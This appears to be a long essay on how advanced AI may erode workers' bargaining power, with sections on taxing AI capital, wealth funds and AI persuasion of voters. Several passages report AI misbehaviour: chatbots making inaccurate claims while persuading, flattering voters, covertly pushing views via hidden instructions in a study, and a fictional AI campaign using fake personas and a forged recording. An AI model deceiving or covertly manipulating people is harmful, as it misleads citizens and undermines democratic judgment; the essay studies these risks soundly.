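Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by pointing to comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, compute that does one job can't do another at the same time, so it makes sense to leave people the jobs in which they save the most compute. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare this to people finding it worthwhile to trade with ants, and suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of the idea.

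Restrepo accepts that people would have something to sell but denies that they would keep the essential work. If AI did half the essential tasks and people did the other half, the AI half would grow while the human half stayed the same size and limited overall growth, so AI would take on both halves. Comparative advantage guarantees only a positive wage, which may not cover food and rent. Farmers gave up most of their horses even though horses still had a comparative advantage over tractors at some tasks.

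Some buyers may insist that a human do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to watch struggle. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even after full automation becomes possible if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, which they call "nostalgic jobs". Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans would survive a large difference in quality, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

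If AI did most of the work, people would still go to concerts and football matches, but jobs like these give workers little power. Restrepo defines supplementary work as work that people value but could lose some of without regarding it as a crisis, so a strike by musicians would not bring down a government. Judges, police officers and soldiers have more power because they can refuse a ruler's orders. Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary, which may be right for economic growth, but it is essential to the rule of law.

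Physical limits could help or hurt workers. If robots improve more slowly than software, plumbers and nurses keep their bargaining power longer than accountants. But if the limit is a raw material, such as the rare minerals in chips, the gains go to whoever owns it. Korinek and Suh add such a material to their business-as-usual scenario and give its owners 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines, even though some tasks can still only be done by people. This happens because the shortage slows the building of new machines, so automation advances faster than the stock of machines grows.

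The most persuasive reply is that adoption may be slow. Thompson and colleagues cite research on jobs that involve checking things by eye, which computer vision could already do. It found that human workers would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. Fortune (2026) drew the related conclusion from Restrepo's model that most human work isn't important enough to be worth replacing. Thompson and colleagues also doubted AI's ability, noting in October 2025 that the best AI scored only 16% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with about 60% for people. GPT-6 Astra has since almost perfectly solved its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which answers their doubts about ability but not about cost.

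Slow adoption postpones the loss of bargaining power without preventing it, but the delay gives workers time to demand secure rights.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predicted that the change would begin with large firms hiring fewer junior staff, which saves money without the trouble of sacking anyone. The firms would later lay people off from the bottom of the organisation upwards. Drago and Laine call this sequence "pyramid replacement", and there is some evidence for its first stage.

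The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. It compared jobs that AI can largely do with less exposed jobs, and adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm at once. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the exposed jobs relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces workers instead of assisting them. Pay changed much less than employment. The study's August 2026 update again found entry-level jobs hit hardest, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

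MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) raises the possibility that the fall may instead reflect employers hiring too many young people after the pandemic. But the fall remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, where the hiring boom was especially strong. Their method also removes the effect of firms that cut back on all kinds of jobs, though not of firms that had hired too many juniors specifically in jobs exposed to AI. The 16% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in six lost a job.

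Hiring figures fit the same pattern. The newsletter article *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, March 2026) reports that about 14% fewer people aged 22 to 25 have been entering the occupations most exposed to AI since 2022, without a visible rise in unemployment.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant increase, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who works in a café after failing to become a programmer counts as employed,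 even if AI is the reason they couldn't get a programming job. Recent graduates are also a small part of any household survey, so a modest effect could go undetected.

In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Three times as many credited AI with a promotion (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). Such surveys can miss some of AI's effect on employment, because workers can't report jobs that employers never advertised, and those who are let go may not know why.

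Evidence on the labour share is harder to interpret. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers' share of output in American business outside farming fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But most of the decline since 2000 came before people used chatbots at work, and economists have blamed it on trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms.

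These figures cannot show which scenario lies ahead. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of AGI in 20 years, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so one would expect a calm labour market in the early years of both that scenario and business as usual. The studies also did not measure bargaining power. That would require finding out whether strikes have become less costly to employers, or whether workers in AI-exposed jobs now win smaller concessions.

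### The intelligence curse

If people's work does lose its value, the political consequences depend on why governments and firms treat people well. According to Drago and Laine, they do so because people provide a return, as taxpayers, employees and customers, and because people can threaten a ruler's hold on power. A state that depends on its citizens' output has reason to build schools and roads, run fair courts and let people exchange ideas, because all of these make citizens more productive. Silicon Valley firms offered their programmers free meals and laundry for the same reason.

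The intelligence curse is the claim that rulers and firms that earn their income from AI will lose this reason to invest in people, as some oil states have. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than in oil states, since AI doesn't run out and could also replace the people who staff the wells, the army and the ministries. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and a rise towards the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%) would suggest that the curse had begun.

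This argument also applies to human services. Most parents will probably still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that the government would have no incentive to fund the schools. The same problem applies to anything that ordinary people buy with spare income. Firms could manage without these customers, because firms and states could sell each other energy, land, chips and robots, and the rich could spend on their own projects, such as settling Mars.

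Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion from the history of welfare. Elites accepted public schools, health care and pensions partly because they needed healthy, skilled and cooperative workers. Once AI and robots end this mutual dependence, elites have a motive to undo those reforms. They would need other people less than feudal lords did, who relied on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith and lived among them under traditional obligations. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family sells nothing and hires nobody, so it has little contact with other people and few transactions for the state to tax.

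Carvalho fears that people's skills would also decline through several feedback loops, making people still easier to replace. A student who reads that AI beats 85% of human programmers may decide not to learn programming, so the next generation is worse at it and firms automate more. People who leave routine work to AI may never acquire the higher skills that develop from it. An economist who has never written a proof, for example, may struggle to supervise technical work. Skills and work habits also spread between people, so children in a neighbourhood where few adults work have fewer examples to follow.

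The loss of junior jobs makes the second loop plausible, because junior work is how people learn senior work. But a general collapse is speculative. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still study the game, often using computers to learn. Chess players study for pleasure, though, and probably few people would learn accountancy for that reason.

Drago and Laine concede that incentives don't determine what happens, because cultures and institutions are strong forces too. For example, Oman and Equatorial Guinea are both autocracies with similar oil wealth per person, but Oman's government built good public services while Equatorial Guinea's left most people in poverty. Their argument is stronger as a prediction of what rulers will be tempted to do over several decades than of what elected governments will do next.

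### Pensioners have power without work

People can get government support even when the economy doesn't need them, as pensioners do. Most pensioners do no paid work, and no employer or army depends on them. Yet under Britain's "triple lock", in place since 2011, the state pension normally rises each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%. Governments have found the triple lock very hard to abolish, largely because so many pensioners vote.

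The history of Social Security, the American public pension, suggests that policy can give citizens political power. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell found that older Americans were once less politically active than younger ones. Social Security gave them an income, time and a benefit to defend, and they became the most active age group. If governments gave everyone a similar benefit before work disappeared, people without jobs might organise to protect it.

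Not everyone who lives without a wage does as well as pensioners. American single parents on cash welfare could vote too, but in 1996 Congress imposed time limits and work requirements on them. They voted less than pensioners did, and many other voters thought they hadn't earned the money. People who lose their jobs to AI would have worked and paid taxes, which should win them some sympathy, but their children might never get the chance.

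As in Norway, the government also still needs the work of almost everyone who is not a pensioner. Pensioners' children pay the taxes that fund the pensions, expect to be old one day, and could strike if a government cancelled elections. If AI did nearly all the work, including that of the police and the army, everybody would be in the pensioners' position, with no work to withhold. The jobless majority could outvote the owners of AI at every election, but they could not shut down the power stations by striking if the owners ignored the result.

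## Can taxes and shared ownership secure citizens if wages cannot?

A majority without jobs could still vote to tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30%. When workers receive 60% of national income, the tax raises 18% of national income. If the workers' share falls to 13%, as in the earlier example with a hundred times as many machines, the tax raises only about 4%. The owners of machines receive the other 87%, so the government could close the 14-point gap by raising the tax on their income by about 16 percentage points.

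The economy in that example has also grown twenty-one-fold, so the 4% would buy over four times as much as the 18% did before. The government would run short of money only if it had to support many people who had lost their wages, or if voters expected public spending to grow with the economy.

Raising taxes on wages would not be enough. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that a wage tax can raise in a simplified economy. The maximum, as a share of output, is s ÷ (1 + εs), where s is the labour share and ε measures how much people reduce their work when take-home pay falls. If a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by 5% (ε = 0.5) and the labour share is 13%, a wage tax can raise at most 12% of output, and only at a rate of 94%.

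Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that the threat is overstated and advises governments not to change the tax base because of it. That is reasonable advice for this year's budget, since most of the recent fall in the American labour share came before AI, but it is a weaker argument against preparing for AI to reduce that share later.

### What governments could tax instead

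Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxing consumption. With a 25% sales tax, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from wages or from existing wealth. The rate is the same whether people spend now or in ten years, so the tax does not discourage saving. High sales taxes make work less worthwhile, but that matters less once few people work, and rates could then be much higher. Evasion, black markets and untaxed activity at home would limit how high they could go. For comparison, replacing all of today's American taxes would take a sales tax of about 37.5%.

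An owner who spends little and reinvests the rest pays very little of this tax. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that only redistributing capital itself would spread economic power as well as income.

Governments can tax computing in two ways. They could use existing systems to collect a sales tax from customers on products such as chatbots and robot cleaners. They could also tax companies on each data centre or factory robot, but this is a tax on capital, so companies will build fewer of them.

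Land is well suited to taxation because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5% of world income, so even taking all of that income would fill only about a third of the 14-point gap. Korinek and Lockwood identify radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits as other suitable things to tax. A government could in theory take nearly all of a monopoly profit without discouraging useful investment, but it is hard to tell a monopolist from a company whose risky bet paid off.

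If a few people own most of the AI and already have everything they want to buy, taxes on consumption will raise little. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, so the government takes about 4% of the capital each year. In another version, where people care more about a steady standard of living and the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%, and the capital still grows by about 7% a year. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the AI or its owners will pay the tax.

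### Would a tax on capital hurt workers?

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when more capital pushed up wages, but will be right once automation is complete.

The richest 1% of American households already own 54% of all household shares in public companies, while the poorest half own 1%. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has it all, the United States scores 0.42. Trammell and Patel suggest that a fully automated economy without redistribution might reach 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa. Owning a home would not help much, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. Trammell and Patel therefore want a steeply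 progressive tax on capital, with large inheritances taxed most because people save less for their heirs than for themselves.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that such a tax could hurt the people it is meant to help. The labour share might fall a long way without reaching zero, partly because AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a return of 3%, new machines must earn 33% however many already exist, or investment stops growing. As long as people still work, they benefit from having more machines. If savers insist on 4% after a 50% tax, they need 8% before it. They therefore invest less until machines become scarce enough to earn 8%, and wages fall. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because savers who can't avoid it by moving their money abroad can still spend the money instead of investing it.

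The effect on workers depends on how much investment falls. In the earlier example with 100 machines, suppose the government takes half of all profits and gives the money to workers. The table excludes wear and tear.

| Case | Machines | Wages | Payments from the tax | Workers' total income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | 100 | 2.76 | 0 | 2.76 |
| Tax halves the number of machines | 50 | 2.06 | 4.85 | 6.91 |
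| Savers insist on their old return | 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

Wages fall in both cases, as Albrecht says, but workers still gain overall as long as at least about 14 of the 100 machines remain. The last row holds only if savers never accept a lower return, and even then the decline would take years. Owners who have run out of things to buy might keep investing however high the tax is, so a capital tax may do the least damage where wealth is most concentrated.

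Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that there will be a problem to solve. Two of his objections, as Slashdot summarises them, are that everyone can have what they need if AI can do everything, and that an AI that capable would be unlikely to keep obeying human property law. The first assumes that the AI's owners will share what it produces, and the second, though it may be right, gives citizens little reassurance.

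### Capital can leave

Suppose two countries have the same amount of capital, and one raises its taxes so much that all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade if the return were 5% a year, and in no more than a year if it were 100%. Tax havens have small economies today because production needs workers, and workers don't move easily. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, and a haven that attracted enough of them might grow too powerful for other countries to punish.

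Governments could tax the owners instead of the machines, since an owner who stayed in Paris would still owe the tax after moving a factory to Dubai. France came close to trying this. Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026) describes how politicians fought over a minimum annual tax of 2% on fortunes of at least €100 million. The National Assembly rejected it in October 2025. To make such a tax work, a government would also have to collect it from owners who emigrated.

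Countries have a mixed record of cooperating on taxes. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies, which include most of the leading AI companies, from the main top-up taxes.

Countries without a leading AI company have a harder problem. They can tax what their residents spend on AI, but the residents need an income to spend. The Philippines employs well over a million people in call centres and back offices, mostly serving foreign firms. If AI takes over that work, the profits go to shareholders abroad, and the Philippines cannot tax those profits through a sales tax. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because poor countries have grown by combining imported machines with underused labour. Natural resources would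 help some of these countries, but foreigners own many of those resources too, including about half of South Africa's.

A small country that taxes foreign technology companies also risks retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A safer course is to buy shares in foreign AI companies early, as Norway's oil fund has done, but the countries that most need the income have little money to invest.

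### Sharing the proceeds

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of need or work. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, or roughly 13% of present output, but less than 1% of the output of an economy twenty-one times as large. The usual objection, that people will work less, would matter little if AI did the work. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment from Alaska's annual dividend to residents, though part-time work increased. That dividend is far too small to live on.

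A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and spends or distributes the returns. Korinek and Lockwood see it as insurance, because it pays little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI makes capital far more productive. Futurism objects that such a fund ties people's welfare to the booms and busts of the tech industry. A fund can reduce that risk by owning shares in many industries and setting payouts as a fraction of its average value over several years.

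The government could also give the capital to citizens directly, an idea called universal basic capital. Piketty has proposed giving everyone 60% of average wealth at age 25, an amount he put at perhaps $150,000 to $180,000 in an interview with The New Republic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of the computing capacity behind a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate. Such a slice might keep its value better than cash if AI became the economy's main input, but it would depend on a data centre that someone else runs and could switch off.

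### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper proposing a public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the paper also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

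Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill in June. According to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax, and a 5% annual dividend would pay each American a little over $1,000. The payments would total about $350 billion a year, or around 1% of output, so they could supplement wages but not replace them. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes this as sweeping influence over the sector. The bill has not become law, but most Americans favour the transfer of stock, according to Tilo (2026) in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust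 collapses*.

*Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree, 2026) reports that President Trump has also said the public should get a cut of the AI boom. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds such as Norway's. One obvious difference is that an oil field usually belongs to the state from the start and cannot move.

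Congress has already enacted a small version of universal basic capital. A July 2025 law puts $1,000 into an account invested in American shares for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% annual return, the money would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

Governments have often waited for the economy to change before creating new taxes. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, cites the welfare state and the modern income tax as responses that sometimes came late. Waiting is riskier this time because people who have lost their jobs to AI can no longer strike.

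### Who could take the money away?

A government that stops paying a basic income saves money, while an employer who stops paying wages loses the workers' labor. For this reason, Carvalho doubts that elites would support a basic income. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people cannot rely on a transfer that the payer can cancel.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful and argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Their reasons are that nobody will need high pay as an incentive to work hard, and that voters regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. This answers the worry that voters would refuse to tax the owners, but it doesn't show that the owners would keep obeying the voters.

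Constitutional rights can make payments harder to withdraw. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Illinois struck down cuts to public employees' pensions, even though the state was badly short of money, because the state constitution forbids reducing those benefits. Social Security has no such protection. The US government deported Ephram Nestor for past membership of the Communist Party and stopped his benefits, although he had paid into the system for 19 years. In 1960 the US Supreme Court upheld the decision to stop paying him, holding that Congress could change the benefits.

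In 1976, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to save part of the state's oil revenue in a fund whose principal the legislature cannot spend, but the annual dividend rests on an ordinary law. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government, and politicians backed down. But after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 voters chose a governor who promised full payments, but the legislature set the 2025 dividend at $1,000, when the old formula would have given well over $3,000. The principal survived, but the payments depended on each year's budget, even though the recipients could vote, work and strike.

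Norway's much larger fund, worth about $2 trillion, has weaker legal protection. A guideline says governments should spend about 3% of it a year, but any parliamentary majority can drop that guideline. Most governments have roughly kept to it because the parties agree on it and voters trust them. Citizens receive public services instead of a dividend, and no Norwegian can sell or withdraw a personal share. This has kept the fund intact, but it leaves individuals with no claim of their own if the consensus breaks down.

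Individually held assets look safer because a government would have to take them from millions of owners, but Argentina did take over about $30 billion of private pension accounts in 2008. Owners can also lose their assets by selling them. When Russia gave every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, many who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of investors ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling the shares would prevent this. Trammell and Patel consider a similar safeguard, a limit on how fast people may spend their capital, since anyone who ran out could never earn it back.

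Individual ownership also means that the government must tax citizens to get money from the shares, which gives them a reason to ask how it is spent. A public fund pays the government directly, as oil does, so it could itself bring on the intelligence curse. The best protection is probably to give people individual shares that they cannot sell, with a constitutional ban on confiscating the shares or stopping their dividends.

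Even this works only if companies pay the dividends and officials obey the courts. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power without being needed for production, because AI may make many of them able to cause destruction. A researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment on their essay that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. The researcher added that if the threat did work, rulers would see a large, free population as a danger and try to reduce it.

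## Can citizens still form their own judgments and decide together?

People who can no longer strike can still vote, and voting has a value that doesn't depend on anyone's labour. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that, under the right conditions, a crowd of ordinary people makes better decisions than its members would alone. Suppose voters face a question that has a right answer, such as which of two policies would reduce unemployment more. Suppose also that each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and that their errors are independent (one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely). According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if p is above 50%, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

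With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, about 551 choose correctly on average. Luck rarely changes that number by more than 50, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose all 1,001 voters follow the same AI adviser, which is right 80% of the time. Because they all vote the same way, the majority is also right only 80% of the time. That is less often than before, even though each voter is better informed.

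The damage starts long before everyone follows the AI. In this table, voters who don't follow it judge for themselves and are right 55% of the time.

| Voters who follow the AI | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 57% | 87% |
| 200 | 60% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 80% | 80% |

Suppose 100 of 1,001 voters follow a mistaken adviser, and each of the others has a 55% chance of voting correctly. Those 901 voters cast about 496 correct votes on average, just short of the 501 needed for a majority. In a very large electorate, if each voter who doesn't follow the adviser votes correctly with probability p, a mistaken adviser swings the result once the share of voters who follow it exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). That share is about 9% if p is 55%, and 17% if p is 60%.

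Real electorates have never met the theorem's conditions. In the 1970s most Americans who watched national television news got it from one of three networks, and people have always copied their parties, churches and neighbours, so 99.9% isn't a fair baseline. The theorem also implies that if each of the 1,001 independent voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right less than once in a thousand elections. And many political questions, such as how much to tax the rich, have no right answer. On those questions a shared adviser would do a different kind of harm, because the votes would reflect its priorities instead of the citizens'.

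AI could also help. If it raised each voter's accuracy from 55% to 60% and their mistakes remained independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. Much therefore depends on how easily AI changes people's minds and how often they let it.

### What the persuasion experiments found

AI changes minds quite easily when people agree to talk to it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 AI models, which was told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 and 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

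Giving AI personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. AI persuaded people by making many factual claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

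This reduced accuracy. Across the whole experiment, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. With extra training in persuasion, even a free model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

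Chatbots moved opinions about candidates less in the United States, where most voters had already made up their minds, than in Canada or Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

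AFP's *Studies* (2025) reports that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote after talking with a chatbot that promoted a candidate. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. The chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

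AI is now better at persuasion by text than some of the best human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

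The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It produced replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

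Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false. Listeners who can't spot a false claim can't correct for it, so persuasive AI can easily produce the shared errors under which the jury theorem no longer holds.

### Why elections are different

Participants in these experiments were paid to argue about politics with a chatbot, which few people choose to do outside a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an everyday assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants unknowingly got a version with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against their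 view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

The hidden arguments shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study shifted support by 21 points among another group of the recruits. Four in ten people with the biased assistant never heard its arguments, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who heard more of the arguments were no more persuaded, probably because a couple of sentences in a conversation about household budgeting make a weak argument. Participants also rated the biased assistant as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

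This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it counts heavily against the idea that an AI company could secretly decide an election by changing a chatbot's instructions. Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* also argues that AI is unlikely to skew elections soon, and that a slow loss of trust in institutions is a greater worry. But the experiment covered only one issue for eight weeks with a deliberately cautious chatbot, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. Even small effects can matter in a close election, such as the American presidential election of 2016, which was decided by fewer than 80,000 votes in three states.

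### Voters who ask for advice

Some voters start conversations with chatbots about how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT would not tell him how to vote, but it compared the candidates on criteria he chose. Other voters used chatbots for minor local races that get little news coverage, where they might otherwise guess or vote by party.

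Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser", and a researcher told NPR that such a chatbot can leave voters more confident without teaching them anything. Under the jury theorem, flattery is less dangerous than shared bad advice because it confirms each person's own errors instead of giving everyone the same one. But a chatbot that flatters voters doesn't correct their errors, which is the main benefit of having an adviser.

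Requests like Johnson's look rare. Velez and colleagues report that in the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and only 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. These figures understate the number of voters involved, because a voter needs to ask only once. If a typical user had ten conversations a week, up to one user in twenty could have discussed the elections in that week alone.

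Chatbots' advice to voters is often wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that a review of 3,000 voter guides written by leading chatbots found basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, reports that some chatbots also recommend candidates outright. Mistakes about polling dates are easy to measure and will probably become less common as models improve. It is harder to tell whether a comparison of two candidates left out the issue that mattered most.

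### Petitions without much public support behind them

Citizens also influence government between elections through petitions, public consultations and ballot initiatives, in which voters propose a law and then vote on it. These methods work partly because they take effort. If 100,000 people sign a petition, a government can infer that many people care and that somebody managed to organise them.

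AI removes much of the effort of campaigning for a citizens' initiative. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with hidden backers detects widespread anxiety about immigration. It drafts a legally sound initiative for mass deportations, finds sympathetic voters and directs volunteers to them, so that collecting the signatures takes days instead of years. Fake personas posing as mothers, retired soldiers and factory workers then argue for the proposal in local dialects on thousands of forums, and it passes with 58% of the vote. The campaign also uses a faked recording of a politician endorsing the proposal, which is perhaps the only step that breaks the rules for initiatives. Altman normally regards initiatives as a safe outlet for public anger, but in this scenario the initiative has the opposite effect.

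There is evidence for several steps in this fictional scenario. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had an AI ask British adults, in conversation, to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already sympathised with the cause. A campaign could therefore gain many more signatures without changing many people's views, and signature totals would partly reflect which campaign had the best AI.

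AI can also imitate citizens convincingly. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, 948 British adults rated AI imitations of speakers on the BBC's *Question Time* more authentic than the speakers' real answers.

Even before modern AI, fake comments outnumbered real ones in a US public consultation. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student submitted using a computer program. Investigators could find many of the fakes because they repeated the same wording, but AI can word every comment differently.

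Officials who can't tell which comments are real may start ignoring all of them, which would hurt people who have no lobbyist. Governments can check identities, as many already do for ballot initiatives. Identity checks stop invented signatories but not real people whom an AI has persuaded to sign, and they make anonymous criticism harder. Altman also recommends labels on AI-generated content, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits. Labels would probably help least, since a petition drafted by AI still carries human signatures.

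Easier participation has some benefits. A tenants' group with no lawyer could use AI to draft a competent law, and some of the people whom AI persuades to sign a petition will be glad that somebody asked. But a signature no longer shows much about how strongly the signer feels. A government that wants to know what the public thinks could instead consult citizens chosen by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do, because nobody can add supporters to a random sample.

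### AI that helps people agree

Assemblies are slow and expensive because moderators have to run the discussions and experts have to brief the members. AI might make them cheap enough to use often. The best-known trial tested the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of British participants each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised that statement, and the AI revised it.

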